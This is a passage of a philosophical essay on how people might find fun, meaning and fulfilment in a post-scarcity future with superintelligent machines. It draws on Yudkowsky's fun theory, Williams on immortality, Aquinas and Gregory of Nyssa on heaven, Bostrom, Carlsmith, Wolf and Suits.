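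In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody should have to live in the shadow of vastly superior minds. His example is the Culture, the society of Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its citizens are beautiful and healthy, have glands that release drugs on command, and usually choose to die after about four hundred years. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the ships and the larger settlements. Citizens who want something ask a Mind, so they have little reason to become more capable. Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the divine lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children who are supposed to be the heroes. He sees two remedies: planners can keep superior minds out of the areas where humans compete and make plans, or they can change human temperament so that people don't mind being unnecessary.

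He would also have people grow slowly into something like Minds themselves. One reader objected that among six billion people, somebody would want to grow as fast as possible and would soon overshadow the rest. Rules against this, the reader argued, would hold one person back because others weren't ready. Another reader thought the Culture's humans need the Minds for protection, since every human society has had would-be conquerors. A society could meet both worries with a superior power that only keeps the peace, but people would still know it was there, and some might feel overshadowed by it.

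Competition among ordinary humans causes a milder version of the same problem. Our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where many people could be the best at something and most had some say in decisions. Today hardly anyone can be the best of six billion or persuade a national government. The sequence treats both as faults that a better world should correct.

Dangerous options should be hard to reach. *Devil's Offers* discusses John C. Wright's *Golden Age* novels, in which people live surrounded by temptations such as perfectly realistic virtual worlds and intensely pleasurable drugs. Someone who resists for centuries may never recover from giving in once. *31 Laws of Fun* proposes making options harder to unlock the more dangerous they are. Someone who can build a gun from scratch will know what happens when they pull the trigger. By the same reasoning, people might be free to edit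 their own brains once they understand them well enough to do it themselves.

Readers of *Devil's Offers* suggested less demanding safeguards. One noted that people in Wright's own novels can sign a contract that lets a chosen guardian keep them from addictions by force, so one sensible decision can protect them in moments of weakness for the rest of their lives. Another pointed to Windows XP, which restores the old screen settings after a few seconds unless the user confirms the change. A brain edit could likewise undo itself after a week, provided the edited person could not simply confirm it. These proposals look better than the lock, because a brilliant neuroscientist can still become an addict, and it is easier to know how to make a change than how to put it right.

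Finally, Yudkowsky urges caution in editing minds. Planners should first see what they can achieve by changing the surroundings, then prefer small mental changes to large ones. This is a shift from 2002, when he was happy to move the feelings associated with eating to a different activity.

### Table legs, tea and endless life

*Complex Novelty* opens with a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a man whose mind runs on a computer, has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Earlier he wrote more than three hundred comic operas, proved new results in group theory and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. Software he calls his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals and makes him love it. Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying. Another table leg teaches Peer nothing, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind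 that changes so little is scarcely experiencing time.

He also reads the passage as claiming that Peer has run out of better things to do. A reader disagreed, arguing that the exoself chooses Peer's pursuits at random, so table legs happened to follow group theory and an opera might come next. On this reading, which fits the passage better, Peer could still find novelty but doesn't need it, and the question is whether anything is wrong with not needing it.

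The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a person who lived long enough without changing would run out of reasons to live. *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who drank an elixir of life and has been forty-two for three hundred years. She is cold, indifferent and bored, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies. Williams argues that people keep going because of their categorical desires, which give them a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. People want a comfortable bed, by contrast, only on the assumption that they'll be alive to sleep in it.

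He then argues that Elina faces a dilemma. If her character stays fixed, everything that could happen to a person of that character and make sense to her will eventually have happened. If her character changes enough to keep her interested, the woman who enjoys the later centuries may care about nothing that Elina cares about now, and it is unclear why the present Elina should look forward to them.

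Fun theory accepts the second half of the dilemma and tries to make it harmless. In *Complex Novelty*, people do change, but gradually, and each new ability grows out of what they have already learned. Growing up gives this view some support, since people keep few of their ambitions from age six to forty, yet hardly anyone thinks they should have refused to grow up. But that comparison covers only a few decades, and Williams could accept it while doubting that it holds over a million years.

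The American philosopher John Martin Fischer disputes the first half in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). He distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove she can overcome her fear of heights has no reason to climb it again once she has done so. Good meals, sex, music and prayer are repeatable because the desire for them comes back after a while. Elina could have a fixed character and still enjoy them for ever if she spaced them out and mixed them with other things. Fischer adds that it is unfair to demand that an endless life never be boring, since nobody demands this of an ordinary one.

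Whether desires keep coming back is an empirical question, and all the evidence comes from people who lived for about a century at most. Many people in their eighties still look forward to lunch, which is encouraging for the resident but is very weak evidence about Elina, who lived much longer.

Bostrom discusses repeatable pleasures in passages of *Deep Utopia* quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. He allows that a person might exhaust the interest of Shakespeare after a few decades of study. But a cup of tea can be enjoyable without being interesting, and he suggests that the 162,330th cup, on a two-hundredth birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. The number is one more than the number of Peer's table legs, so this is presumably a reply to Egan and to Yudkowsky's horror.

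Bostrom also considers a civilisation that can develop no further. He compares life there to a kaleidoscope, in which fixed rules produce an endless series of different patterns. Whether that life would be boring depends on whether a person delights in each new pattern or sees only trivial differences between them. Yudkowsky gives an example of a trivial difference in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), where he writes that replaying one level of *Super Mario Brothers* until the end of time would be no less repetitive if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. Bostrom seems to accept that the patterns could be seen either way, as he grants that they share a sameness at one level. He suggests that people who run out of art could adjust their standards a little, so that finer differences began to interest them.

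### Would it be a loss to edit boredom out?

If people can adjust their standards, they can also remove boredom altogether. Pearce expects future technology to make boredom neurochemically impossible. Whether that would be good depends on what purpose boredom serves.

Williams thought boredom was almost a kind of perception, through which people notice how poor their relation to their surroundings has become. If he is right, a designer who removes boredom leaves that relation just as poor and prevents people from noticing. Peer would then have a poor relation to his surroundings without noticing it.

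Boredom doesn't reliably show that an activity lacks value, though. According to an essay in Philosophy Now, people can be bored by a book that means a great deal to them. They get bored when a task is too easy, but also when it is too hard or when they are tired.

Yudkowsky defends boredom on the basis of human values alone. Evolution probably gave it to us because animals that explore find better food and better methods, but a mind could explore efficiently without it. In his example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would look for better methods for as long as the search was worthwhile, then keep using the best one with no sense that anything was missing. Humans have come to want new things for their own sake, just as they want sex even when they are using birth control. *In Praise of Boredom* ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the few traits without which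 the future would lose most of its value.

He does not want to keep all boredom. Nobody should get bored with breathing, which is necessarily repetitive and which other activities depend on. Nobody should get bored with learning from evidence either, since that leaves an immense range of particular things to learn. Novelty matters at the levels in between, where people choose which problem to work on or which story to read. So he is willing to edit boredom, and differs from Pearce over how much of it to remove.

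Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, extend the inquiry to minds of any kind. They define a function that takes a mind and a piece of information and returns "true" when the mind has fun with it. The mind must be able to turn the information into knowledge, and must either be doing so for the first time (novelty fun) or enjoy the process itself (process fun). A biologist who finds a new beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Euler may have had process fun when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many primes, some two thousand years after Euclid's. Possible minds range from one that never has fun to one that always does, even while washing dishes without a break.

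Ziesche and Yampolskiy cannot prove that any human has access to infinite fun. An infinite supply of information doesn't guarantee it, because the function that records what a mind enjoys could be false for all but a finite part of that information. Their definition also needs repair. Taken literally, it makes every new fact fun, including each number in a telephone directory, although they remark that many novelties are boring. It also counts Peer's carving as process fun, because he enjoys it. We would need another argument to decide whether Peer has lost anything, since the function only records enjoyment.

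One way to look for that argument is to compare two people who are equally happy for a century. One learns Greek, designs bridges, raises children and takes up the cello. The other has no capacity for boredom and makes tea all day, every day. Many people will think the first life better. If so, they value the variety or the learning, since neither person is ever bored. Boredom then matters mainly because it pushes people towards variety, and an engineer might find a more pleasant way to do that, such as a stronger curiosity or a slight dip in bliss when a person has nothing more to learn from an activity. Pearce and Yudkowsky could probably both accept such a design. A strict hedonist will say that the two lives are equally good, and that we prefer the first only because we imagine being bored in the second.

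### One temperament's taste?

An early commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* asked whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or his own. Many people are happy to keep winning the same way for years, and seem to want a new car or a promotion more for the status than for anything they might learn. Another reader contrasted people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who must have the newest *Final Fantasy*. Yudkowsky's readers were also an unusual group, and one of them pointed out that some people find both reading and discovery awful.

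Psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues have asked people about something close to novelty: a "psychologically rich life", full of varied and interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. Such a life need not be especially pleasant or serve any purpose. In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness* (2020), they asked people in nine countries to choose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a psychologically rich one. About 7% to 17% chose the rich life, depending on the country. In a second study, they asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted, and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or psychologically richer. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said psychologically richer.

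Going by the first result, a future built entirely around novelty would match the first choice of roughly one person in ten. But people who put happiness first may still want a good deal of variety, and the answers about regret suggest that many do. The participants were also choosing in a world where happiness is hard to achieve. If happiness were freely available to everyone, more of them might choose richness, though we can't learn how many by surveying people today.

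A psychologically rich life also differs somewhat from what fun theorists have in mind. A passenger on a long and eventful journey might have one without solving any problems or making any tools, so even the choice of people who preferred such a life does not show that they favor living by their own strength. A later review by Oishi and Erin Westgate, from 2022, reports that people who lead such lives tend to be more curious than others, as we would expect if the taste for novelty depends partly on temperament.

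Differences in taste also raise a question of fairness. The *Mario Kart* player in the comments on *In Praise of Boredom* noticed that people who need ever more complex fun would use far more energy than people who are content to go bowling. He proposed dividing the resources equally, so that the novelty-seekers could use their half at an accelerating rate while the bowlers made theirs last much longer.

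### Do the demands fit together?

Fun theory's requirements may be too demanding to meet all at once. Some of them are in strong tension with each other, and *31 Laws of Fun* leaves working out how to satisfy them all together as an exercise for the reader.

Consequences and safety are the easiest pair to reconcile. If nothing can go wrong, nothing people do matters much, but people don't want a driver who glances away for two seconds to spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair. *31 Laws of Fun* suggests penalties proportional to the mistake, so that touching a hot stove still causes a blister.

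Kindness is harder to provide for, because in a safe world the resident may never be able to do anything for her husband that he couldn't easily get without her. In the 2002 essay, Yudkowsky considers games as a possible solution, since she might help her husband conquer a kingdom that he could not conquer alone. But her help is worth much only if he would have been unhappy to fail. The planners must either leave some unhappiness in the world for the sake of altruism or alter people so that giving someone a great benefit feels as good as saving them from disaster. Yudkowsky was not sure that altruism was worth the added unhappiness, and hoped for a more elegant solution. He would not have minded if altruism became rare, provided that everyone had the chance to perform at least one altruistic act.

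Self-direction has a similar problem. Options that bypass a challenge make it feel less real, even to people who refuse them. A post-instrumental world always has such options, so somebody has to remove them, and people then live within limits that a more powerful agent has set. The sequence would handle this with stable rules that are the same for everyone, which is better than having a guardian steer each life. Someone still has to write the rules, and the people who live under them would have reason to want a say.

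The most serious conflict is between novelty and caution. To keep finding new problems forever, people must keep getting smarter, but the sequence also warns against large changes to their minds. *Complex Novelty* tries to meet both demands by having people grow only as fast as they can absorb what they have learned. This may work, but over a very long life, steps that each looked small would add up to a very large change.

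One test is whether anybody can describe such a world in convincing detail. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought that stories about daily life after the arrival of superhuman minds would never grip present readers, whose emotions suit a hostile universe. By 2009 he was giving advice on how to write them. The *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* criticizes the book for containing several stories but none set in its utopia, though the reviewer doubts they could write one either. Nobody has yet described such a world convincingly, but this is weak evidence that nobody could live in it, since a medieval peasant would have described an office poorly.

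### What the resident would get

The conflict between novelty and caution hardly arises for the resident, because a century is too short to learn everything an unaltered human can learn. She would use her body hard and live among perhaps fifty people who know her well. She could learn Greek by studying it, and build a boat from wood she had cut herself. If she built it badly, it would sink and she would have to swim ashore. Nobody would tell her how to fix the design unless she asked, and perhaps not even then. By sixty she would understand things that were beyond her at thirty, and if she wanted a slightly better memory, she could have one after a trial period.

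She could not take the most powerful drugs until she had met some demanding condition, and she could not finish the boat by pressing a button. If she disliked boats, Greek and every other kind of difficulty, she might find this life earnest and tiring. Suppose she would rather go bowling with the same friends every Wednesday for 100 years. The stricter parts of the sequence imply that she would be wasting most of those evenings. The 2002 argument describes one kind of lasting fun without ruling out others, so it gives no reason to stop her.

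## The view that sublime and mystical experience is the highest good

Some people would give up many ordinary good things for the few hours they remember best. Sanderson notes that people often count ecstatic experiences, in which they seem to lose themselves in love, art, nature or God, among the most valuable of their lives. If so much of a life's value lies in a few hours, a civilisation with enormous resources might do best to provide more such hours and make them better. Religious thinkers developed versions of this view long before anyone thought of redesigning a brain, and they had to answer the objection that such a life would be dull.

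### The sight of God as complete happiness

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, held that only the sight of God could make anyone completely happy. He argues for this in the part of the *Summa Theologiae* published online as New Advent's *Question 3. What is happiness*. People who see an eclipse know that something caused it, and they keep inquiring until they understand the cause. Aquinas thinks the world affects us in the same way. We can work out that it has a first cause, which he takes to be God, but not what God is, so we still want to know. Nobody is completely happy while they still want something, so complete happiness requires seeing what God is. The sciences can't show us this, because they begin with the senses and reach only as far as the senses can lead.

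Aquinas calls happiness an activity of the intellect, which delight accompanies. A miser can't get money just by wanting it. He has to get hold of it first, and then he enjoys having it. Similarly, the mind first reaches God by knowing him, and delight follows. On this account, an engineer who produced only the delight would not have produced happiness, because the knowledge of God would be missing.

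In heaven this activity would be single and unbroken. In this life sleep and business interrupt it, so people can have only an imperfect share. They get a larger share from contemplation, which is focused on one thing, than from an active life busy with many things.

An unbroken activity with one object sounds tedious. Aquinas replies elsewhere that nothing becomes tedious while we view it with wonder, and that no created mind could stop wondering at God, because it could never fully comprehend what it saw. This is in tension with the eclipse example, in which people's wonder showed that they still wanted something. Aquinas could say that the blessed know what God is and wonder only at how far God exceeds them. But then their wonder no longer leads them to search for anything, and it is less obvious why it should prevent boredom.

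Someone who doubts that God exists can agree that people want to understand why things are as they are, but has no reason to expect that seeing any single thing would satisfy that desire.

### Progress without end

Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, made endless desire a part of heaven. In *Moses and the Vision of God*, a commentary on the Book of Exodus, he asks why Moses begged to see God after God had already appeared to him many times. God refuses, and Gregory thinks the refusal grants the request. God has no limit, so nobody can finish seeing him, and to see him is never to stop desiring him. Gregory thinks God shows Moses only his back because Moses is meant to follow him, and anyone who sees his guide's face is heading the wrong way.

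Gregory thought this progress would be steady rather than restless. A man climbing a sand dune slides back down despite his great strides, but a man on rock can keep going up because his footing is firm. For the man on rock, standing still and moving forward are therefore the same thing.

In a dialogue on the soul, which New Advent also publishes, Gregory's sister and teacher Macrina compares souls to vessels that grow as God's blessings pour into them. Whatever a soul receives makes it able to hold more and eager for more, so it can always be full and still have more to receive. In Yudkowsky's fun theory, people also stay interested by growing, but they need a supply of new problems, whereas Gregory's soul has God as its only object.

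Aquinas and Gregory therefore disagree about whether happiness lies in finding or in seeking. First Things' *Dynamic eternity* quotes the historian of philosophy Richard Sorabji, who places Gregory in a tradition that sees human happiness as seeking the truth. Wittgenstein, by contrast, compared a perplexed philosopher to a fly trapped in a bottle, which suggests that it would be better never to have been perplexed.

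Dillard (2016), in *Imagine That*, doubts that complete happiness requires endless growth. A glass sunk in a limitless ocean is completely full, although it holds very little of the ocean. A soul of fixed size might likewise be completely happy with as much of God as it could take in. Dillard also asks whether a thing that grows without limit remains the same thing. Adding words to "Snow is white" produces a different sentence each time. Gregory can answer that a soul, unlike a sentence, has a capacity to grow. Dillard finds it hard to explain that capacity without picturing a swelling glass, which can't literally describe a soul that has no parts. He does not conclude that the doctrine is incoherent.

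The philosopher Jonathan Hill raises a simpler objection in *In Defence of Inactivity* (2018). He points out that painting a wall doesn't become more worthwhile because the wall is infinitely large, and that listing facts about God for ever might be as dull as listing numbers. He also compares souls that always approach union with God but never arrive to Tantalus, who in Greek myth stood for ever beside food and water he could not reach.

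The comparison with Tantalus seems unfair to Gregory, whose soul enjoys each gain, while Tantalus gets nothing. If the good were finite and a soul closed half of the remaining gap every century, its tenth century would bring less than a thousandth of the whole. Gains from an infinite good need not shrink like that. The objection about the wall is stronger, because something can be endless and still be dull. *Defending heaven's desirability* (2019) proposes a more promising example, the deepening love between family, friends and God. People already value such love for reasons unrelated to how long it lasts.

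Hill would rather give up the search for an activity that never bores anyone. The desire to win the lottery ends once it is satisfied, but the desire to remain a millionaire can go on being satisfied for as long as nothing changes. Someone whose desires were all of the second kind, and all satisfied, could do nothing for ever without getting bored. Hill thinks Williams overlooked this by assuming that people become bored whenever nothing prevents it. But Hill admits that a man whose only desire was to stare at a wall would be just as safe from boredom. Serenity explains how an endless life could be bearable, but Hill has to add that the serene person is in the presence of God to explain why that life would be good.

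### Extrapolating from the best moments

People who don't believe in God can argue for a similar future from their own memories. In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes as one of the reader's possible future selves and asks the reader to recall a moment of bliss, perhaps in love, in a triumph shared with friends, or in a prayer that seemed to be heard. In the best such moments, people feel that they have woken up and ask why life can't always be like this. Within an hour, "the ever-falling soot of ordinary life" has begun to cover the memory. Eventually they are relieved to return to normal, because human beings are not built for lasting bliss.

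The future self says that such a moment comes no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun", written in yellow ink, comes to the actual sun. Reaching that life requires three changes. First, people must overcome ageing and disease, since seventy years is too short to make a serious start. Second, they must expand their minds, because they may be missing whole kinds of value, as a creature without ears misses music. Third, they must raise their capacity for pleasure carefully, since all emotions have a function. The change can be as gradual as growing up. It also involves much more than bliss. The future self has read the books in every library and has ideas that can form only in someone with enormous experience.

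The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the letter the best depiction he has seen of what he calls a sublime utopia. He contrasts this with a concrete utopia, which people can picture in detail, such as one friend's hope of sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games all day. Carlsmith worries more that concrete utopias are too small than that they are unappealing. Bostrom once imagined great apes deciding whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas among the advantages. Humans can have unlimited bananas, but the apes would have missed almost everything else about human life.

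Sublime utopias avoid this mistake by pointing to something we can't yet understand, but they can leave us with little to want. People may find eternal union with God less exciting than a heaven where they meet their families again, and separation from God sounds much less frightening than torture.

Carlsmith's solution is to start with the best moments of actual lives and imagine going much further in the same direction. His argument can be put in five steps:

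1. Some moments in actual lives are much better than ordinary life.
2. They are better because of something in people's brains and bodies that can vary by degree.
3. Brains, or other suitable physical systems, could take it much further than any human brain has.
4. Taking it further would keep making experience better.
5. So a future could contain experiences far better than any human has ever had.

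None of this requires mystical experiences to be true. Carlsmith supports the third step by noting that the human brain runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at a few hundred metres per second at most, both far below physical limits. This is good evidence that much larger and faster minds are possible, but weaker evidence that they would feel better. A brain uses roughly the same power when bored as in rapture, so power isn't what makes rapture good.

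The fourth step is the hardest to support. Even if we know which way experience gets better, we don't know how far the improvement continues. A second spoonful of sugar may improve a cup of tea, but the twentieth ruins it. Rapture might also stop getting better at some point, or be good partly because people come back from it. According to Sanderson, people often feel more loving and content when they return to themselves, a benefit that endless rapture couldn't provide. The philosopher Christopher Hamilton, whom Sanderson cites, suggests that a person can live in the spirit of rapture but denies that anyone could be in that state all the time.

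Carlsmith sees this difficulty. He thinks that if he is wrong, it will probably be because human values are small, and people don't or can't care about states much deeper and more intense than the ones they know. But he expects that people who reached those states would recognise in them what they had loved in their own best moments. Bostrom's gradual path would let people check this at each stage by comparing the new state with the last one, and they could stop if it was no better. That would protect them from a sudden mistake, but it would help less if each change also altered their standards, as happened with Peer, who approved of his table legs.

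Planners would also have to decide which part of a good moment to extend. When friends celebrate a triumph together, the moment includes the friends and what they have done as well as the feeling. Planners who extend only the feeling may end up with something like hedonium, while extending the friendship might lead to a society in which people know each other far better than anyone can now. Carlsmith applies his method to relationships, communities and ways of knowing as well as to peak experiences, so he is not claiming that only those experiences matter. Anyone who calls them the highest good has to show that nothing else would improve as much, and the example of friendship gives a reason to doubt that.

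Intensity is a poor guide to value for another reason. Sanderson notes that people can feel ecstatic while committing acts of violence, and someone who ranked experiences only by how exalted they felt would have to rank some of that ecstasy highly.

### Contemplatives who want more than bliss

Many mystics would object to a future of unending bliss. Buddhist meditators describe states of absorption, called jhana, as extremely blissful, but many Buddhist teachers value jhana only as a step towards insight. Jhana ends when the meditation session does, whereas these teachers describe enlightenment as a permanent change in the person. Other meditators think the bliss is worth having for its own sake.

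The teachers' testimony supports the first step of Carlsmith's argument, that some states are much better than ordinary life, but not the idea that we should maximise those states. A maximiser could reply that jhana is only a step because it ends, and that engineers could make it permanent. The teachers would presumably answer that a person can feel blissful for ever without understanding anything.

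Aquinas would agree with them that the feeling is not the goal, but he would disagree about what the goal is. Gregory concludes that seeing God means following him wherever he leads. Together they would give an engineer several different instructions, none of which would be to maximize bliss.

### Awe as a failure to measure

The writer Sarah Constantin doubts that the sublime deserves such reverence. She suggests defining it as the subjective experience of infinity, which she suspects is merely the experience of losing count, or of being unable to judge how large something is or how long it lasts. People can tell at a glance that they are looking at one or two objects, but more than seven look at first like "many". In Genesis, for example, God tells Abraham to count the stars, if he can.

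She also speculates about how this might happen in the brain. In artificial neural networks that recognise images, the higher levels respond to an object whatever its position or colour. Feeding such a network's output back in as input for long enough produces pictures like those made by DeepDream, with intricate patterns at many scales. Ordinary perception may limit a similar process in the brain by keeping things in proportion, so that each has a finite size, a place in time and a finite importance. If that sense of proportion fails, something can seem infinitely vast or infinitely important, which would explain why the sublime inspires worship. The main objection doesn't depend on the details of this speculation.

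If Constantin is right, people who pursue the sublime may be weakening their ability to tell what matters. Someone who is overwhelmed by a wildflower may be unusually observant, but someone who can be overwhelmed by anything has lost that ability. Constantin describes a mistake she has often made, in which a person remembers something as awe-inspiring and mysterious, looks for a theory that will preserve the mystery, and finds that the facts don't allow it. Her first example is the attempt to prove that God exists.

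She thinks that people who search in this way look back towards childhood and faith, and may stunt the powers they actually have. "Beyond", she writes, "is not a place you can get to". Being in love with infinity is, in a way, being in love with things breaking, because even mathematicians describe an unbounded sequence by how finite limits fail. Whatever bound anyone chooses, some term exceeds it.

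The objection becomes more serious once people can redesign minds. Building a mountain range that overwhelmed the resident would take a great deal of rock. Damaging her sense of proportion until a teaspoon overwhelmed her might take far fewer resources, so planners who wanted as many sublime experiences as possible would have a reason to do that instead.

Kant agreed that the sublime involves a failure. He thought that nature gives us the idea of infinity only when the imagination's greatest effort proves inadequate (Epoché Magazine, 2025). But according to *What's the Difference Between a Painting and a Sunset?*, he also thought that the failure of the senses awakens reason, which can grasp infinity. Constantin's mathematical example fits this account rather well. Nobody can count all the whole numbers, but a child can understand that there is no last one, because you can always add one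 more. In *Horizon of Error*, Pitton (2024) finds a related idea in Nietzsche, who thought that being aware of our cognitive limits can encourage us to pursue knowledge.

These replies defend only awe that leads to understanding, and Constantin does not object to that. She thinks the universe really is vast, and that people can feel awe at it while they move outward with the scientists, mapping what they have reached and looking towards what they haven't. She thinks it is no accident that Carl Sagan, the great modern poet of this feeling, was an astronomer. People who keep a sense of proportion can take on grand explorations. Gregory's climber would be one of them, since he stands on rock and his capacity grows as he climbs. Bostrom's future self also tells people to enlarge their minds before they increase their pleasure.

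This kind of awe can run out, however. The resident might find a mountain range endless at twenty but know every path by fifty, and she would then need new things to be in awe of. Many of the best moments in life, such as being blissfully in love, also don't depend on a feeling of infinity. Constantin gives a strong reason not to maximise that feeling, but Carlsmith can still extrapolate from love or friendship.

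### A century of high moments

James found that mystical states rarely last more than an hour or two. If the resident had an hour of rapture every day, it would fill about 36,500 hours, or roughly 4%, of her century. She could accept this limit and arrange the rest of her life to support that hour, with music, friends, long silences and clear night skies. She would need to take on other projects, such as building a boat, only if they helped bring on the rapture.

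Aquinas would approve of the silences and tell her that complete happiness must wait for the next life. He would add that she can have an imperfect share of it now, and more than most people ever had, because neither work nor illness has to interrupt her contemplation. Gregory would tell her not to expect to reach the end of that contemplation.

Bostrom's future self would want to change her brain so that the bliss lasted, but only after she was safe from ageing and had a larger mind. She might spend decades learning to hear kinds of music that no human can hear now. By ninety she might have experiences that nobody alive today could describe, so nobody today can tell her how much of her old life would be worth giving up for them.

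Constantin's objection suggests a check the resident could make along the way. She has reason to carry on if she understands more about the stars after ten years of looking at them in awe, but she should ask someone to change her back if she has begun to find ordinary objects such as teaspoons overwhelming.

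## Achievement and purpose when nothing needs doing

Many philosophers hold that a good life consists largely in doing worthwhile things, so someone who felt wonderful for a hundred years but did nothing could still have missed something. They would say that a resident who arranges her century around a daily hour of rapture, and values building a boat only if it helps bring the rapture on, undervalues building the boat. Their view faces an obvious difficulty in a post-instrumental world, where a machine could build a better boat much faster than she could.

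### Loving what deserves it

Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, describes staying up all night to finish her daughter's Halloween costume. She does it out of love, not because she thinks losing sleep is good for her or because she has a duty to make the butterfly wings stand out at a good angle. People devote themselves to philosophy, the cello or a garden in much the same way, and Wolf thinks such attachments give a life meaning, which she distinguishes from both happiness and morality.

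On her account, a person's life has meaning if they care deeply about something worth caring about and act on that care, for example by making, protecting or honouring the thing. Only admiring it isn't enough.

Wolf tests the second condition on Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone uphill forever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined the gods taking pity on him and putting a substance in his veins that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would turn a wretched life into an excellent one. Wolf doubts it, because nothing ever comes of the rolling. She can think of only two ways the substance might work. Either it makes Sisyphus see something in the task that isn't there, or it dulls his mind until he can't notice that the task is futile. Both would leave him worse off in at least one respect. Peer, who happily carves table legs, is in much the same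 position.

Usefulness alone doesn't make a life meaningful either. Suppose the rolling stone scares off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby village. Wolf thinks that if Sisyphus neither knows nor cares about the villagers, his life has no more meaning than before.

Her account requires a way to tell which things are worth caring about. She counts basketball as worthy and sudoku as unworthy because she thinks the value of basketball doesn't depend on whether a particular person likes it. But a keen solver could say the same of sudoku. This distinction matters more once machines do everything useful, since the activities that remain may be more like sudoku than like nursing the sick.

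### Games as the occupation of utopia

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that pastimes were what should remain. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defends the insect in Aesop's fable who played all summer while the ant worked. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Thomas Hurka sets out the full definition in his half of *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas). A game has a goal that people could reach without playing, such as getting a ball into a hole. It has rules that forbid the most efficient means, such as carrying the ball there by hand. Players accept the rules because the rules make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing, since he would rather use one.

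If the farmer could have the machine for free and still chose the scythe, he might well be playing a game. Abundance therefore turns much ordinary work into games. One of Suits's utopians could order a house by telepathy but builds it by carpentry, because carpentry takes more skill. Suits concluded that games would be everyone's main pursuit in utopia and that playing them is the highest good.

An article in the New Statesman (2019) points out that the fun of playing games doesn't explain why people admire great players, practise for years or feel proud of how they played. Hurka explains the value of playing games by arguing that difficult activities are good in themselves. Building up a successful business is an achievement, while tying a shoelace isn't for most people, largely because the business is so much harder.

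Hurka offers a simple model, which he admits is artificial. Each goal that a person reaches counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are therefore worth seven units. Suppose instead that the resident fells a tree and saws planks to make a hull, and spins flax and weaves canvas to make a sail, all to have a working boat. The four small goals count for one unit each, the hull and the sail for three each, and the boat for seven, for a total of 17. If the boat never floats, she loses its seven units and keeps the other ten. Hurka also suggests giving little value to achievements that repeat a single kind of step, which would lower the value of Peer's table legs.

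In Hurka's view, loving a good thing for what makes it good is also good, so players who love a game for its difficulty gain a further good that a golfer who cares only about the prize money does not.

The philosopher John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of Hurka and Tasioulas, replies that the main good in games is play, not achievement. According to *Games and the Good Life*, which objects to both men's views, Tasioulas thinks achievement in a game is worth having only if playing the game is already good for some other reason. This seems right for at least some games. Friends who bowl badly together every Wednesday achieve almost nothing, but their games still seem worth playing.

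Hurka thinks games are in one way a lesser good. He admires Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods because Mandela's equally difficult activity also freed a country. Utopians could play at medicine, following every step a doctor takes now. But if anyone could cure the patient by pressing a button, the player would not have the good of curing someone who would otherwise have stayed ill. Hurka thinks a utopia could still be better on balance than any world that needs doctors, much as a world without pain is better than one with pain and compassion.

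### Shallow and deep redundancy

In the shallow redundancy that Bostrom describes in *Deep Utopia*, machines take every paid job. The writer Calum Chace notes that some jobs might remain for people where customers insist on a conscious worker, though conscious machines could take those too. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom suggests that people might still want their priests, prostitutes and politicians to be human.

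The end of paid work could be a heavy loss. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares how exposed jobs are to automation with how satisfying and meaningful workers find them. In data from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate were the less satisfying ones. By 2023 that pattern had disappeared, and AI threatened tasks done by teachers, therapists and senior executives. Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom overlooks an intrinsic connection between work and meaning.

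Evidence on people without jobs gives some reason to doubt that wellbeing depends so closely on work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reviews studies of many such groups. People who lose a job against their will often feel much the same from day to day, but their life satisfaction falls, their health suffers and more of them die early. Yet when unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise even if neither their income nor their routine changes. Part of the harm therefore seems to come from being out of work when one is expected to have a job, which would not happen if nobody worked. However, retirees can usually look back on decades of work, which a resident of a world without work could not do.

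*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes Gregory Conti's fear that AI will destroy the chances for meaningful achievement through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation. The essay replies that AI may dull lazy minds but could inspire daring ones to greater science and art. This is plausible while daring people still contribute something to the result, but it offers little comfort once AI does better without them.

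Bostrom considers shallow redundancy the easier problem. His answer is a culture of leisure, with schools that teach children to enjoy conversation, nature and the arts instead of preparing them to be useful.

In deep redundancy, leisure loses its point as well. Someone who gardens to have a beautiful garden, or hunts through shops for the right antique, could get a better result by asking a machine. Machines would outdo even parents. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes a passage in which Bostrom supposes that a perfect artificial parent exists and concludes that "you would in fact be slightly harming your child" by doing the job yourself. Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape, and suggests that without necessity people might become contented blobs.

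Learning would probably require human effort for longer than any other activity. To put knowledge of Greek directly into someone's brain, a machine would have to read billions or even trillions of synapses, work out what they encode and change them without damaging the person's memories or personality. Bostrom thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this, so people may go on studying long after all jobs have been automated.

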